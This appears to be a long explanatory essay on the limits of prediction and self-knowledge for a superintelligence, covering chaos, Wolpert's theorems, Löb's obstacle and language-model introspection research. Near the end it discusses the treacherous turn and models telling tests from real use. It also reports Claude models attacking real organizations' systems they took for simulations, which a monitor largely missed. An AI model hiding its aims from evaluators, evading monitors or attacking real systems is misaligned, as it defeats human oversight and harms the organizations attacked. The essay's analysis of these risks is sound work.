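AI has made weather forecasts better, and they now take far less computing, but it hasn't much changed the limit on how far ahead they can reach. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026), Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues tested a model based on Pangu-Weather, one of the leading AI systems. It gave useful forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns 9.1 days ahead. Such models don't show the butterfly effect seen in physics-based simulations, where tiny changes to the starting weather make errors grow explosively early on. The team also trained a model to run backward and work out the weather of 6.5 days earlier, although a physics simulation run in reverse becomes unstable almost at once.

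They trace both oddities to the training data, which leave out the smallest and fastest motions. In a toy atmosphere, models trained on complete data behaved more like real physics, but their forecasts were about seven times worse. The official versions of Pangu-Weather show the same tradeoff. The version that moves ahead a day at a time is useful for 9.3 days, and the version that moves an hour at a time for only 2.0, although the hourly version also takes 24 times as many steps, each of which can add error. These results count against the assumption that foresight comes from knowing more, because a forecaster who learns only the average effect of the small eddies can do better than one who tries to follow each of them and gets some wrong.

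Vonich and Hakim forecast much further than nine days ahead, but only by using records of the weather they were forecasting. They ran GraphCast, another AI weather model, from the recorded weather on a date in 2020. They compared the result with what had happened, adjusted the starting conditions slightly to reduce the error, and repeated this many times. On average, the adjusted starting conditions cut the error at ten days by 86 percent, and forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days.

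Vonich and Hakim have shown that some starting point leads GraphCast to the right weather a month later. Their method needs the later weather to find that starting point, so nobody can use it to forecast next month. A forecaster would have to pick out the right starting point from all the others that fit today's measurements equally well. Some of the adjustments to the starting point also seem to correct GraphCast's own faults, since they reduced the errors of another model, Pangu-Weather, by at most 21 percent.

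| Forecast or estimate | Days ahead | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| AI model tested by Hassanzadeh and colleagues | 9 | Present-day data |
| Mid-latitude limit estimated in 2019 | About 15 | Starting errors ten times smaller than today's |
| Average of many forecasts, estimated in 2015 | Up to about 23 | Many runs with slightly different starts |
| GraphCast with adjusted starts (Vonich and Hakim) | 27.5 | Knowledge of the weather that followed |

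The studies behind these figures measure skill in different ways, so the comparison is rough, but none of the figures is close to a year.

### Chaos in the brain

If brains are chaotic too, even a superintelligence could not foresee everything a person will think or do. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) reviews the evidence, from molecules to societies.

Single neurons and small groups of them can be chaotic. When a light flashes slowly, the retina responds to each flash in the same way. Above 9 flashes a second, its response repeats only every two flashes, above 12 only every four, and above 15 it becomes chaotic and people report a flicker. In rabbits, the part of the brain that handles smell is normally chaotic but settles into a regular rhythm when the rabbit smells something familiar.

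The evidence that the whole brain is chaotic is mixed. Electrodes on the scalp pick up an irregular signal, and researchers disagree about whether it is chaos or noise. The evidence is clearer for epileptic seizures, during which forecast errors double every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. At that rate, measuring the brain a thousand times more precisely would extend a forecast by three to five seconds.

AI Impacts concludes that nobody could completely predict a human brain, which may be true but goes beyond the evidence. The jostling of atoms affects behavior only if every level in between amplifies it, and it could average out at some level, such as that of whole neurons. AI Impacts thinks an unbroken chain of amplification is likely in at least some parts of the brain some of the time, but admits that this is hard to show.

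Some researchers think the brain benefits from being unstable. RIKEN's *Chaotic dynamics in the brain may enable probabilistic thinking* (2024) reports a computational analysis suggesting that chaos helps brains estimate probabilities. The Transmitter's *Is the brain uncontrollable like the weather* describes the "critical brain" hypothesis, which holds that brains work best on the border between order and disorder. Both ideas are still tentative.

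Ordinary forecasts about people don't depend on any of this. A machine might lose track of Anna's neurons within a second and still be right to give her an 80 percent chance of quitting her job tomorrow, because she has told three friends she plans to and has rented an apartment in another city.

### Steering what you can't predict

Professional pinball players avoid the chaotic parts of the table, as Heninger himself points out. They catch the ball on a flipper, then send it up a ramp that scores well and returns it to them. His conclusion that nobody can plan for steady success in a system whose behavior they can't foresee is therefore wrong about pinball. In the discussion of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* on the web forum LessWrong, one reviewer quotes the writer Gwern as saying that professionals can play for days without losing a ball, until they are too tired to continue.

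A player who can touch the ball can control it even in the chaotic part of the table. Suppose a machine measures the ball's path after every bounce and nudges it back to within a tenth of a millimeter of the planned one. The next bounce multiplies that error by about five, to half a millimeter, and the machine corrects it again. This can continue for as long as the machine works, and the machine never has to predict more than one bounce ahead. A passive observer with a million times the precision, about the width of an atom, could predict only 12 bounces.

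Engineers regularly control chaotic systems that they can't predict well. A commenter in the same discussion cites tokamaks, which use magnetic fields to hold plasma hot enough for nuclear fusion. The plasma is extremely chaotic and would escape in milliseconds, but fast and fairly simple control systems keep it in place. The commenter argues that speed, strength and foresight can substitute for one another, so a controller that reacts quickly enough can work even with poor predictions.

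A tiny push can have a huge effect on a chaotic system, so some readers say that chaos makes the system *easier* to control. But you need to know which push to make. If you can foresee a push's effects for only one bounce, you can control only that bounce before you have to look again.

Steering a chaotic system therefore requires continued contact with it. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* points out that the system stops doing what you want once you lose that contact. Other agents closer to the system can also undo your influence, even if they are less intelligent, because they can react sooner. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) notes that anyone who wanted to control the weather would have to adjust their efforts every day.

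The same page describes a story in which an AI's remark slightly changes the listener's tone of voice in the next conversation, setting off a chain of events that ends with deadly nanofactories. Planning this would require something close to Laplacean knowledge if the AI couldn't intervene again, but far less if it could keep watching and correcting.

A machine could face all these limits and still predict far better than people do. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that many arguments from chaos would also rule out human planning, since plans require prediction and the world is full of things nobody can predict. Humans do plan, so the world must contain a good deal of regularity, and the question is how much of it people have yet to find. The post argues that there is no good reason to assume little is left. That seems right, but the argument gives no way of estimating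 how much there is.

Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman have argued that intelligence matters less for long-term goals, because detailed prediction fails and everyone has to rely on rules of thumb. Their evidence includes Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive scores than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They expect people aided by narrower AI systems to be able to compete with a superintelligence. AI Impacts is sympathetic to the argument but thinks this conclusion is unlikely, because good rules of thumb are hard to find and people are bad at many things that aren't chaotic.

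### A question that defeats any predictor

Chaos would not prevent a mind with perfect measurements from predicting the world, but the limit that Wolpert (2007) described in *Physical limits of inference* would still apply to that mind.

A hypothetical machine lights a green lamp for yes and a red lamp for no. At nine o'clock, someone asks it whether its red lamp will be on at ten, when it has to answer. Either answer will be wrong, because lighting the green lamp for yes leaves the red lamp off, and answering no turns the red lamp on. Turing's program H fails in the same way to predict program D.

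The machine couldn't avoid this problem by refusing to answer questions about its lamps, because in a universe with strict laws the same question can be asked without mentioning them. Under the laws of physics, each possible state of the universe at ten o'clock with the red lamp on leads to a particular state at noon. We can list those noon states and ask whether the universe will be in one of them. This is a question about the future of the physical world, and the machine can't be sure of answering it correctly, even if the right answer is loaded into it beforehand.

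David Wolpert's formal version starts with U, the set of all histories of the universe that the laws of physics allow. An *inference device* is a pair of functions on U:

- X, the *setup*, describes how someone has prepared the device, including which question it faces.
- Y, the *conclusion*, is the device's answer, yes or no.

Let Γ be any feature of the universe, such as the color of the sky at noon. The device *infers* Γ if, for each possible value g of Γ, some setup guarantees a correct answer to "Is Γ equal to g?" In every history with that setup, the device's answer Y must be yes exactly when Γ = g.

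The first theorem is that every device fails to infer something. Suppose a device is asked whether its own answer is "no". To be correct, it would have to answer yes exactly when it answers no. The proof does not rely on chaos, quantum physics or limits on computing power, and it covers devices that observe, remember or control things as well as those that predict.

According to a second theorem, two devices can't both infer each other if each can be set up in any way, regardless of how the other is set up. Suppose the first is asked whether the second is answering yes, and the second is asked whether the first is answering no. The first is right only if their answers match, and the second is right only if they differ, so they can't both be right.

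Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, then defines a *universal device* as one that can infer every feature of the universe under consideration and emulate every other device there. Emulating a device means correctly working out its answer for any setup. No two devices can emulate each other, so there can be at most one universal device, and there may be none. Wolpert calls this group of results a "monotheism theorem", somewhat tongue in cheek. His companion "intelligent design theorem" states that a universal device would have to be infinite and could be universal at only one moment.

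The theorems still allow a great deal of prediction. For any single feature of the universe, some possible device infers it, and a second machine could watch the first one's lamps and report them correctly. Wolpert himself says the limits often don't matter in practice, since people usually want answers to particular questions. Someone who wants to know whether it will rain tomorrow doesn't need the machine to answer questions about its own lamp.

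The second theorem is much weaker when the devices need only be right with high probability. Wolpert shows that two of them can then sometimes infer each other almost perfectly. But if their setups are statistically independent, their accuracy is again strongly limited. When each device has two possible setups, chosen by its own fair coin toss, the product of their accuracies can't exceed 1/4, where an accuracy of 1 means always right and 0 means no better than guessing. Both devices could score 1/2, for example, which means each is right three times out of four.

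All of these results also assume that the predictor is part of the universe it describes and has to give its answers there. They don't apply to Boethius's God, who sees all of time from outside it. Laplace didn't specify where his intellect was, but any machine that people build will be inside the universe.

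## Whether a mind could know itself completely

The question Wolpert's machine can't answer correctly is about its own lamp. Yet writing about AI often assumes that a machine would find itself the easiest thing to know, because a program can read its own code, while people can't look inside their own heads.

Yudkowsky coined the term "seed AI" for a machine that would understand, modify and improve itself. LessWrong's wiki entry *Seed AI* describes such a machine as improving itself by "rewriting its own source code without human intervention". Yudkowsky observed that people can think about their thoughts but not about their individual neurons, and he expected a machine to do better. He suggested giving it a sense for code, like our sense of sight.

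In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro defined a self-improving AI as one that "understands its own behavior" and can improve itself. *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) argues that almost any machine with a goal will try to model how it works and then improve itself. The reason, he said in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is that a change to a machine's code affects everything it does afterward, and a careless one might alter its goals. He argued that machines will therefore try to understand themselves "in detail before getting in there and mucking around".

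Neither Omohundro nor Yudkowsky claimed that a machine would understand itself completely. Omohundro argued that it would have a motive to understand itself, but a motive doesn't guarantee success. Yudkowsky expected a young AI to understand only small parts of itself, because its own design would confuse it as much as any other complicated thing would.

Reading the code would also reveal less than it might seem to. The program that runs a modern language model is fairly short, and the model's behavior depends mostly on its weights, the numbers produced by training. Llama-3.1-70B has about 70 billion of them. Reading them at one per second would take more than 2,000 years and would not by itself explain the model's behavior, just as reading a person's genome would not explain why they dislike a particular relative.

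A mind that knew itself completely would know its own program, keep a full record of its present state, foresee its own choices and prove that its reasoning is sound. Only the first of these is clearly possible.

### A program that contains its own text

The obvious way to write a program that prints its own text fails. You start with an instruction to print something, but that something has to include the instruction, along with whatever the instruction prints, and you never finish. The solution is to use one piece of text twice. Suppose somebody obeys this instruction:

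> Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

They end up with an exact copy of it. Outside the quotation marks the words are an order, and inside them the same words are the material for the order to work on. In the programming language Python the trick fits on one line:

```
c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)
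```

The part in quotation marks is a template for the whole line. The last command fills the template in with a copy of itself and prints the result.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, compare such programs to a self-reproducing machine that John von Neumann imagined in the late 1940s. The machine carries a blueprint. It makes two copies, builds a new machine by following one, and attaches the other to the new machine. The blueprint doesn't need to contain a picture of itself, because the machine copies it without interpreting it.

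The logician Stephen Kleene had already proved the general result in 1938. His second recursion theorem covers any computable procedure f that turns one program text into another and always finishes. For every such f, there is a program e such that

program e behaves exactly like program f(e)

To get a self-printing program, let f(x) be a program that prints x. Then e does what f(e) does, which is to print e. Similarly, whatever a program can do with a text it is given, such as counting the letters or looking for mistakes, another program can do with its own text.

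A program can even simulate itself, provided that the simulation stops after some number of steps. But if each simulated step takes ten real ones, after 1,000 steps the program has reproduced only the first 100 steps of its own run. In those 100 steps, the simulated program has reproduced only 10.

A machine can have a copy of its own program without knowing everything that follows from it. For example, Turing showed that no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will eventually halt, even when given the program's code.

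### Three switches and no room to spare

A program's text can stay the same while it runs, but its memory keeps changing. Suppose a machine's whole memory is three switches, each either on or off, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible states. Recording the current state takes all three switches. If the machine uses one switch to record whether a door is open, the other two can represent only four of the eight states.

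A bigger memory would not let a machine hold a complete record of itself. A machine with n bits has 2^n possible states, and specifying which one it is in takes n bits. You could add a second memory to hold a record of the first, but then the machine would have no record of the second.

Compression helps if the machine doesn't use all its states. Suppose the third switch always copies the first. Then only four states occur, and the first two switches are enough to identify the current one. But the machine can't use the third switch to remember the door, because the first switch determines the third's position. In general, if part of a memory determines the whole state, the rest of the memory can't hold anything new.

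Compression also saves very little space for memories in general. Any given scheme can shorten fewer than one state in 500 by ten bits or more. The self-printing program is an exception because it is so repetitive that the text in quotation marks determines the rest of the line.

A finite machine can't keep a complete, up-to-date record of itself while its memory holds anything else. It can keep an old or partial record. For example, a laptop that hibernates saves the contents of its working memory to its disk, but that record leaves out the disk's other contents. A larger machine can store a complete record of a smaller one, so engineers may have a full snapshot of an AI that the AI itself has no room to store. Aquinas's God doesn't have this limit, because God's knowledge of himself is not a record separate from him.

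Brcic and Yampolskiy give a different argument, which they call a proof sketch. They argue that a process aware of itself would also have to be aware of that awareness, and so on forever, which would take infinite resources. A second process could monitor the first, but then a third would have to monitor the second. A finite machine can't extend this chain forever, so something in it goes unmonitored. If the processes monitor one another in a ring, the ring counts as one large process that nothing monitors.

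The infinite regress is the weak point in Brcic and Yampolskiy's argument, because a self-printing program describes all of itself, including the part that does the describing, in a single line. They might reply that a description isn't awareness, but then their result would depend on what awareness is, whereas the argument from counting switches does not.

### Foreseeing your own choices

Suppose a robot predicts every morning whether it will turn left or right at the gate, and its program then makes it turn the other way. Its prediction will always be wrong, however fast its processor is. Yet nothing in the robot is random, so a neighbor who knows its program can predict every turn, as long as the neighbor doesn't tell the robot the predictions.

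The philosopher Karl Popper used arguments of this kind in 1950 against the view that classical physics makes everything predictable. He imagined a calculating machine, built from ordinary Newtonian parts, that tries to predict its own future. Its information about itself would always be out of date. Popper compared it to the hero of Laurence Sterne's novel *Tristram Shandy*, who spends a year writing about the first day of his life. If somebody gave the machine the missing information, the machine would change.

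Popper later extended the argument to history. A society's future depends partly on what its members will discover, and nobody can know a discovery in advance, because knowing it would mean having already made it.

Popper thought his argument showed that even classical physics leaves the future open. Critics, among them the philosopher John Earman, objected that he had confused whether the present determines the future with whether anyone can predict it. The robot's turn follows from its program, even though the robot can't predict it. The objection seems right, but it doesn't refute Popper's point about self-prediction.

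Donald MacKay, a British physicist who studied the brain, made a subtler argument in 1960. Suppose your brain is as mechanical as a clock, your beliefs are part of its state, and a scientist works out from its present state that you will order soup. If she tells you her prediction and you believe it, your brain is no longer in the state she started from, and the prediction may fail. She could instead work out a prediction that will be true if you believe it, but it may be false if you don't, so you could reject it without making a mistake. MacKay concluded that no complete description of your brain's future could be correct whether or not you believed it. In that sense your choice is open *for you* until you make it, even though a scientist who says nothing could predict it.

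The philosopher Alvin Goldman replied to such arguments in 1968 by imagining that he found a library book that correctly described his whole life, including his reading of the book. An author who knew how he would react to each page could have taken those reactions into account. Such a book is possible if the reader doesn't mind it being right, but not if the reader, like the robot, always does the opposite of what it predicts.

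Economists had reached a mathematical version of this point in 1954, when they were asking whether a published forecast could be correct if people reacted to it. It can, as long as their reaction changes smoothly with the forecast. Suppose you are contrary, so that a forecast that you will order soup with probability p makes you order it with probability 1 − p. The forecast is correct if

p = 1 − p

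so p = 1/2. You can correctly foresee the odds of your ordering soup, but not whether you will. The robot at the gate can't do even this, because its reaction jumps from one certainty to the other.

Most choices don't involve defying a prediction. You can be confident that you won't burn your house down tonight. Planning depends on such predictions, since there is little point in buying flour unless you expect to bake. A cooperative robot could foresee its next turn by deciding early and keeping to the decision.

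But even a cooperative mind can't foresee all its decisions before it makes them. Suppose it had a quick method that always gave the result of its slow deliberation. It would have no reason to deliberate slowly, so the quick method would become its way of deciding. It would then need a still quicker method to foresee those decisions, and no method can be quicker than itself.

### Trusting a rewritten version of yourself

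An AI might be designed to act only after proving that the action is safe. Before replacing itself with a faster version that follows the same rule, it couldn't examine every action the new version would ever take, so it would try to prove that everything the new version proves is true. If both versions used the same axioms, the AI would have to prove that its own proofs are reliable.

In 1955 the logician Martin Löb published a theorem that stands in the way. Let T be a system of axioms that includes basic arithmetic and that a program can list. For any statement P:

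> If T proves "if T proves P, then P is true", then T proves P.

T can therefore prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only if it can prove P. If T could prove this for every statement, it could prove every statement, including 0 = 1.

The proof uses a sentence closely related to B, which led Lampert and Waldrop's perfect reasoner into contradiction. Let L be the sentence "If T proves L, then P", and assume that T proves "if T proves P, then P is true".

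1. Suppose T proves L. A proof is something that T can check, so T also proves that it proves L. Putting the two together, T proves P.
2. So if T proves L, T proves P. T can follow this reasoning too, and proves that it is so.
3. By the assumption, T can go from "T proves P" to P. So T proves "if T proves L, then P".
4. But that is L. So T proves L, and by step 2 it proves P.

An ordinary system of axioms avoids that reasoner's contradiction because, by Löb's theorem, it can't prove its own freedom from error.

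In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle to self-modifying AI. An AI could avoid it for a while by approving a replacement that uses slightly weaker axioms. Suppose it starts with 100 extra axioms, each stating that anything the system can prove without that axiom and the ones above it is true. It can approve a replacement with 99, which can approve one with 98, but after 100 replacements there are no extra axioms left.

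The obstacle applies only to a proof that *everything* the new version proves is true. An AI can still prove particular facts about its replacement, such as that a new sorting routine always gives the same results as the old one. It can also accept weaker assurance than proof. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at Yudkowsky's institute, describes a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that lets a reasoner learn to trust its own future probabilities.

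In practice, engineers test the new version of a self-rewriting program. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "Gödel machine" that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change would help. Zhang and colleagues report that later systems have given up on such proofs, and that the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, judges its rewrites by outside benchmarks. People, too, go to sleep expecting to be reasonable in the morning without any proof that they will be. Whether a machine's goals would survive the rewriting is a separate question.

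Zhang and colleagues also conjecture that a system must be able to simulate and evaluate itself to keep improving itself without human help. Their conjecture is about a formal model, and it is less plausible outside that model. An AI that tried random changes on copies of itself and kept the best-scoring copy might improve for a long time without understanding anything about how it worked.

### What language models report about themselves

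You can't learn much by asking a language model what is going on inside it, because it has learned from an enormous number of human descriptions of inner life and can produce another on request. A better test is whether the model has *privileged access*, which *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains with the example of hunger. You know you are hungry without watching yourself open the fridge. Similarly, a model has privileged access if it can report something about itself that an outsider couldn't work out from the same text.

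The best-known experiments are in Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), which Anthropic first released in October 2025. Lindsey planted concepts in a model's activations, the long lists of internal numbers it computes while processing text. He recorded the activations for a request to talk about a word such as "dust" and subtracted the average for other words. He then added the difference to the activations during an unrelated conversation, in which he asked the model whether it detected an injected thought.

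A successful answer had to make sense, report an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then name the concept correctly. The report had to come first so that the model couldn't infer the injection from its own words. Lindsey used 50 randomly chosen words. With the best injection strength and network layer, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 percent of the time. In 100 trials with no injection, it never reported one. The injections also didn't make it answer yes more often to unrelated questions, which rules out a general tendency to say yes as the explanation.

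The model failed the test four times out of five, though. After Lindsey injected "ocean", the model once denied having any injected thought and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." When he asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, only 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had detected the concept. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable" and warns that the models may have invented many of the details in their answers.

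In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's side of a conversation, where it made no sense. The model's next answer described the word as an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations from just before that word, the answer described the word as intended. The model's account of its own intentions therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state, and Lindsey could make that account false by altering that state.

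Researchers have since found similar effects in models that anyone can download. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports them in three such models, but the results depended heavily on the prompt. Adding a document with background on introspection cut one Llama model's accuracy from 75.2 percent to 37.9 percent but helped a smaller Qwen model. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), Lederman and Mahowald also found that results depended heavily on the prompt, though some evidence of introspection survived their controls. The models could detect an injection without being able to identify the concept. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) adds that injections can push a model toward saying yes, which would make it look better at detecting them than it is. Lindsey checked for this in Opus 4.1, but his result may not carry over to other models.

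Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, make the most serious criticism. In Lindsey's trials, altering the model's activations also put it in an unusual state, so a model that could detect only the unusual state would have passed. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some subject. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported an injected thought in these trials. When the researchers offered a third answer, that the prompt was the cause, Llama did little better than chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

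They don't conclude that models can't introspect, and they had no access to the model that Lindsey tested. But their result counts against treating his experiment as strong evidence of self-knowledge. Detecting that something is odd is still useful, just as a person with a fever knows that something is wrong before she knows the cause. But she can usually tell a fever from a hot room, and these models could not reliably make the equivalent distinction.

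Other tests have also given mixed results. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behavior in hypothetical situations. It did so better than a second model trained on records of the first one's behavior, which suggests that it used something the records didn't contain. But Song and colleagues found that models' stated judgments about grammar predicted their own internal probabilities no better than they predicted those of other models. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), models are also no better at guessing their own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly they choose words, than at guessing another model's. That survey concludes that privileged access is possible "for certain tasks under favourable conditions" but isn't reliable.

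Models do better at reporting habits they picked up in training. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites several studies in which models could describe learned rules that no one had stated to them. Singh and colleagues describe one in which Plunkett and colleagues trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different features. The models then reported those weights accurately. They may have been recalling a stored fact about themselves instead of observing themselves at work. For many purposes recall is good enough, just as people can know that they are right-handed without checking.

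Most of these experiments used models that are now well behind the best, so they are a poor guide to how much a newer model could report about itself. However much models improve, they will still have the limits on memory and self-prediction that apply to any machine of finite size.

### Self-knowledge that a machine could use

A machine can do a lot with partial self-knowledge. If an AI's record of past mistakes shows that it gets one legal citation in ten wrong, it can look up every citation before a lawyer relies on it, without needing an account of what its weights were doing when it made those mistakes. A machine could also log selected measurements, as an aircraft's flight recorder does, or use half its memory to monitor the other half.

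A model can also get outside help in knowing itself. Engineers can store a complete copy of its weights, and they can compare its reports with measurements of its activations, as Lindsey did. That comparison matters because, as he points out, better introspection could make a model's explanations more honest but might also help it deceive people.

Omohundro's self-improving machine needs no more than this either. Before it changes a part of itself, it should find out what that part does and what depends on it, then try the change on a copy. A mechanic can replace your brake pads without knowing what is in the glove compartment, though she has to understand the brakes and should test them before you drive away.

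## Which warnings about superintelligence need omniscience

A machine that can't foresee all its own choices might still hide its intentions from you, as teenagers manage to do. Limits on knowledge refute a warning about AI only if the warning depends on something beyond those limits. Four steps help to find out whether it does:

1. State the conclusion exactly.
2. State what somebody would have to know for the usual argument to work.
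3. Find the weakest assumption that would still support the conclusion.
4. Check that assumption against the known limits.

A friend who says that a chess program will beat you doesn't need to assume that it can calculate every possible game to the end. No computer can do that, since there are far more possible games than atoms in the visible universe. The program only has to look further ahead than you do, and you can download one that does for free. But if your friend said that the program could write down every move of the game beforehand, including yours, a weaker assumption would not be enough.

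The "somebody" in step 2 can be a person or a machine. A warning that passes the test may still be wrong, because hostile machines may never exist.

### Hidden hostility

A company could keep a new AI in a sealed environment, test it for years, and release it only if it behaved well. Bostrom objects that a hostile AI would also behave well, because it would want to get out. It would show its real aims only once it was "strong enough that human opposition is ineffectual" (quoted in Danaher). Bostrom calls this the *treacherous turn*.

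Danaher compares Bostrom's argument to *sceptical theism*, a reply to the problem of evil. When a deer burns to death in a forest fire and nobody ever knows, its suffering seems to serve no greater good, so critics of religion infer that it probably serves none. Sceptical theists answer that we know too little about the possible goods and evils to infer this, and that God may have a reason we can't imagine. Bostrom similarly argues that we can't infer that an AI is harmless because it seems harmless.

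Sceptical theism may undermine ordinary moral judgements. If you find a dying child tied to a tree, you should obviously help. But critics say a sceptical theist has no right to be sure of that, because for all they know the child's suffering is necessary for some greater good.

Danaher thinks Bostrom's argument also has a drawback. Bostrom says an AI might deliberately fail tests to seem weak, and might adjust its thinking if it suspected that programmers were watching. Danaher points out that, if so, a dangerous AI might already exist. In 2015, he suggested that it could be Google's self-driving car or Watson, IBM's quiz-show program.

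Danaher draws two opposite conclusions from this. One is a *reductio*, an argument that an idea must be wrong because it leads to absurdity. If the idea of the treacherous turn makes us suspect Watson of plotting, we should drop or revise that idea and go back to trusting careful tests. Danaher compares Bostrom's doubt to David Hume's point that no number of past sunrises proves that the sun will rise tomorrow. Hume was right, but everyone still sensibly expects the sun to rise.

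The other conclusion is *a fortiori* ("all the more so"). Perhaps these possibilities seem absurd only because we can't imagine what such a mind could do. In that case, even Bostrom isn't worried enough, and people should stop all AI research and hope they aren't too late. Danaher doesn't choose between the two conclusions. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who takes Bostrom's warnings seriously, first thought the comparison unfair, because sceptical theists say we are in this position now and Bostrom was writing about the future. The point about Watson undermined that objection, and Häggström admitted that he didn't know what to make of the comparison.

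Danaher admits several differences. God has the greatest possible intelligence and power, whereas a superintelligence merely has a lot of both. Belief in God affects almost everything else a believer thinks, but suspicion of AI affects only how people deal with AI. Sceptical theists explain away apparent evil, while Bostrom explains away apparent good. God is supposed to have made everything, so the whole world is evidence of his intentions, but testers have seen only how the AI behaves in its box. Danaher thinks this last difference makes scepticism more reasonable about an AI than about God.

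*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists three abilities that a treacherous AI would need: deceiving people, understanding its own circumstances, and planning. None of these requires omniscience, and recognizing a test can take very little knowledge. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests from signs such as a steering wheel that hardly moved. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during a test and turned them down on the road. Engineers had planned the deception, so the cars had no hidden aims, but this small amount of information was enough for them to pass the tests for years.

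Some AI models can already tell tests from real use and adjust their behavior, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). They make mistakes, though. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to rate how much records of conversations looked like tests. Given one record of a test and one of real use, the best model would rate the test higher about 89 times in 100.

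Mistakes like these add up over many tests. Suppose a hostile AI misbehaves whenever it thinks nobody is testing it, and it mistakes one test in ten for real use. Its chance of passing 100 independent tests is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. A more cautious AI would misbehave only when it was almost certain it wasn't being tested. If it misbehaved in just one test in 10,000, it would pass 1,000 tests in a row about 90 percent of the time. But that much caution would make it miss many real opportunities, especially if people watched its real work as closely as its tests.

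The warning that tests may fail to reveal a hostile AI requires only that the AI be a fairly good judge of its own situation. The stronger warning, that no test could ever reveal one, requires an AI that never mistakes a test for real use and can hide its aims from every instrument, including those engineers haven't invented yet. Such an AI would need nearly complete self-knowledge and restricted omniscience about its testers.

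Danaher's dilemma arises only from the stronger warning. An AI's good behavior is better evidence of good intentions the more likely a hostile AI would have been to slip. Watson showed no sign of being able to plot anything, so it was silly to suspect it. An AI that often recognizes tests deserves more suspicion, just as a spotless kitchen is weaker evidence of good hygiene if the restaurant knew the inspector was coming. This suspicion has a particular cause that testers can investigate, whereas Hume's doubt applies equally to every prediction.

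Wielenberg (2025), in *Opaque Theism and Divine Testimony*, makes a similar point about whether people can trust what God tells them. He argues that the doubt comes from the amount of unexplained evil in the world and a record of divine deception about future events, not from sceptical theism. Likewise, an AI's record of deception is a better reason to distrust it than the mere possibility that a clever mind has hidden reasons.

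Anthropic has found that its models can be badly wrong about whether their surroundings are real. In four incidents during tests of hacking ability, Claude models broke into the systems of real organizations. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the internet open. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that in three of these incidents Claude had treated the real systems as part of the exercise. After closer study, Anthropic concluded that this account had relied too much on what the models said they believed. The models' reasoning had been biased toward believing they were in a simulation, despite considerable evidence against it.

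One research model checked for a long time and concluded that it was using a replica of the entire internet. Claude Mythos 5 kept insisting that its surroundings were simulated. But when Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same computer output one piece at a time, without the preceding context, they were much more likely to recognize that it came from a real system. Claude Opus 4.7 realized that its target was a real company but attacked anyway, assuming that the company was part of the exercise.

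A machine that mistakes the internet for a replica is far from one that always detects when somebody is testing it. But the incidents aren't reassuring, because Mythos 5 could have got past one of Anthropic's monitoring programs without any plan to deceive it. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, yet the monitor would have flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the situation as unreal. When Anthropic removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half.

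Newer models have behaved better in tests, but nobody is sure why. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute disagree about whether the cause is better training or the models' awareness of being tested. Bostrom's problem has therefore arisen on a small scale without a superintelligence.

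### Losing a conflict

Bostrom argues that the first superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that nobody could stop it from shaping the future. It would need to be better than its opponents at whatever decides the struggle, but it could be ignorant of nearly everything else.

Hernán Cortés knew very little about inland Mexico when he landed in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, but the Aztec capital still fell in 1521. Cleverness alone would not have been enough. He also had steel, horses, tens of thousands of local allies who hated the Aztecs, and the accidental help of smallpox. A superintelligence would likewise need resources or allies as well as relative efficiency, and how easily it could get them is an open question.

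Superior intelligence alone doesn't support the warning that humanity would *certainly* lose a war against a superintelligence, because luck affects wars. But defeat doesn't have to be certain for a warning to be worth acting on, and a one-in-three chance of losing such a war would be terrifying.

The warning also assumes a conflict between AI and humanity. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne discuss an "alignment survival story", in which AI systems become extremely powerful but leave humanity alone because people have given them human values. One of their several challenges to this story is that AIs will form goals that conflict with ours. Showing that an AI's knowledge would be limited does not settle whether its goals would conflict with ours.

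### Exact control of people and history

Some warnings describe a machine that says one sentence today to cause a particular event in thirty years. If it can't intervene again, it needs to know how everyone will react, how others will react to those reactions, and so on. That would require something close to Laplacean knowledge, which chaos makes impossible for any machine that has to measure the world. The machine's own future discoveries would also change what happens, and it can't know those in advance.

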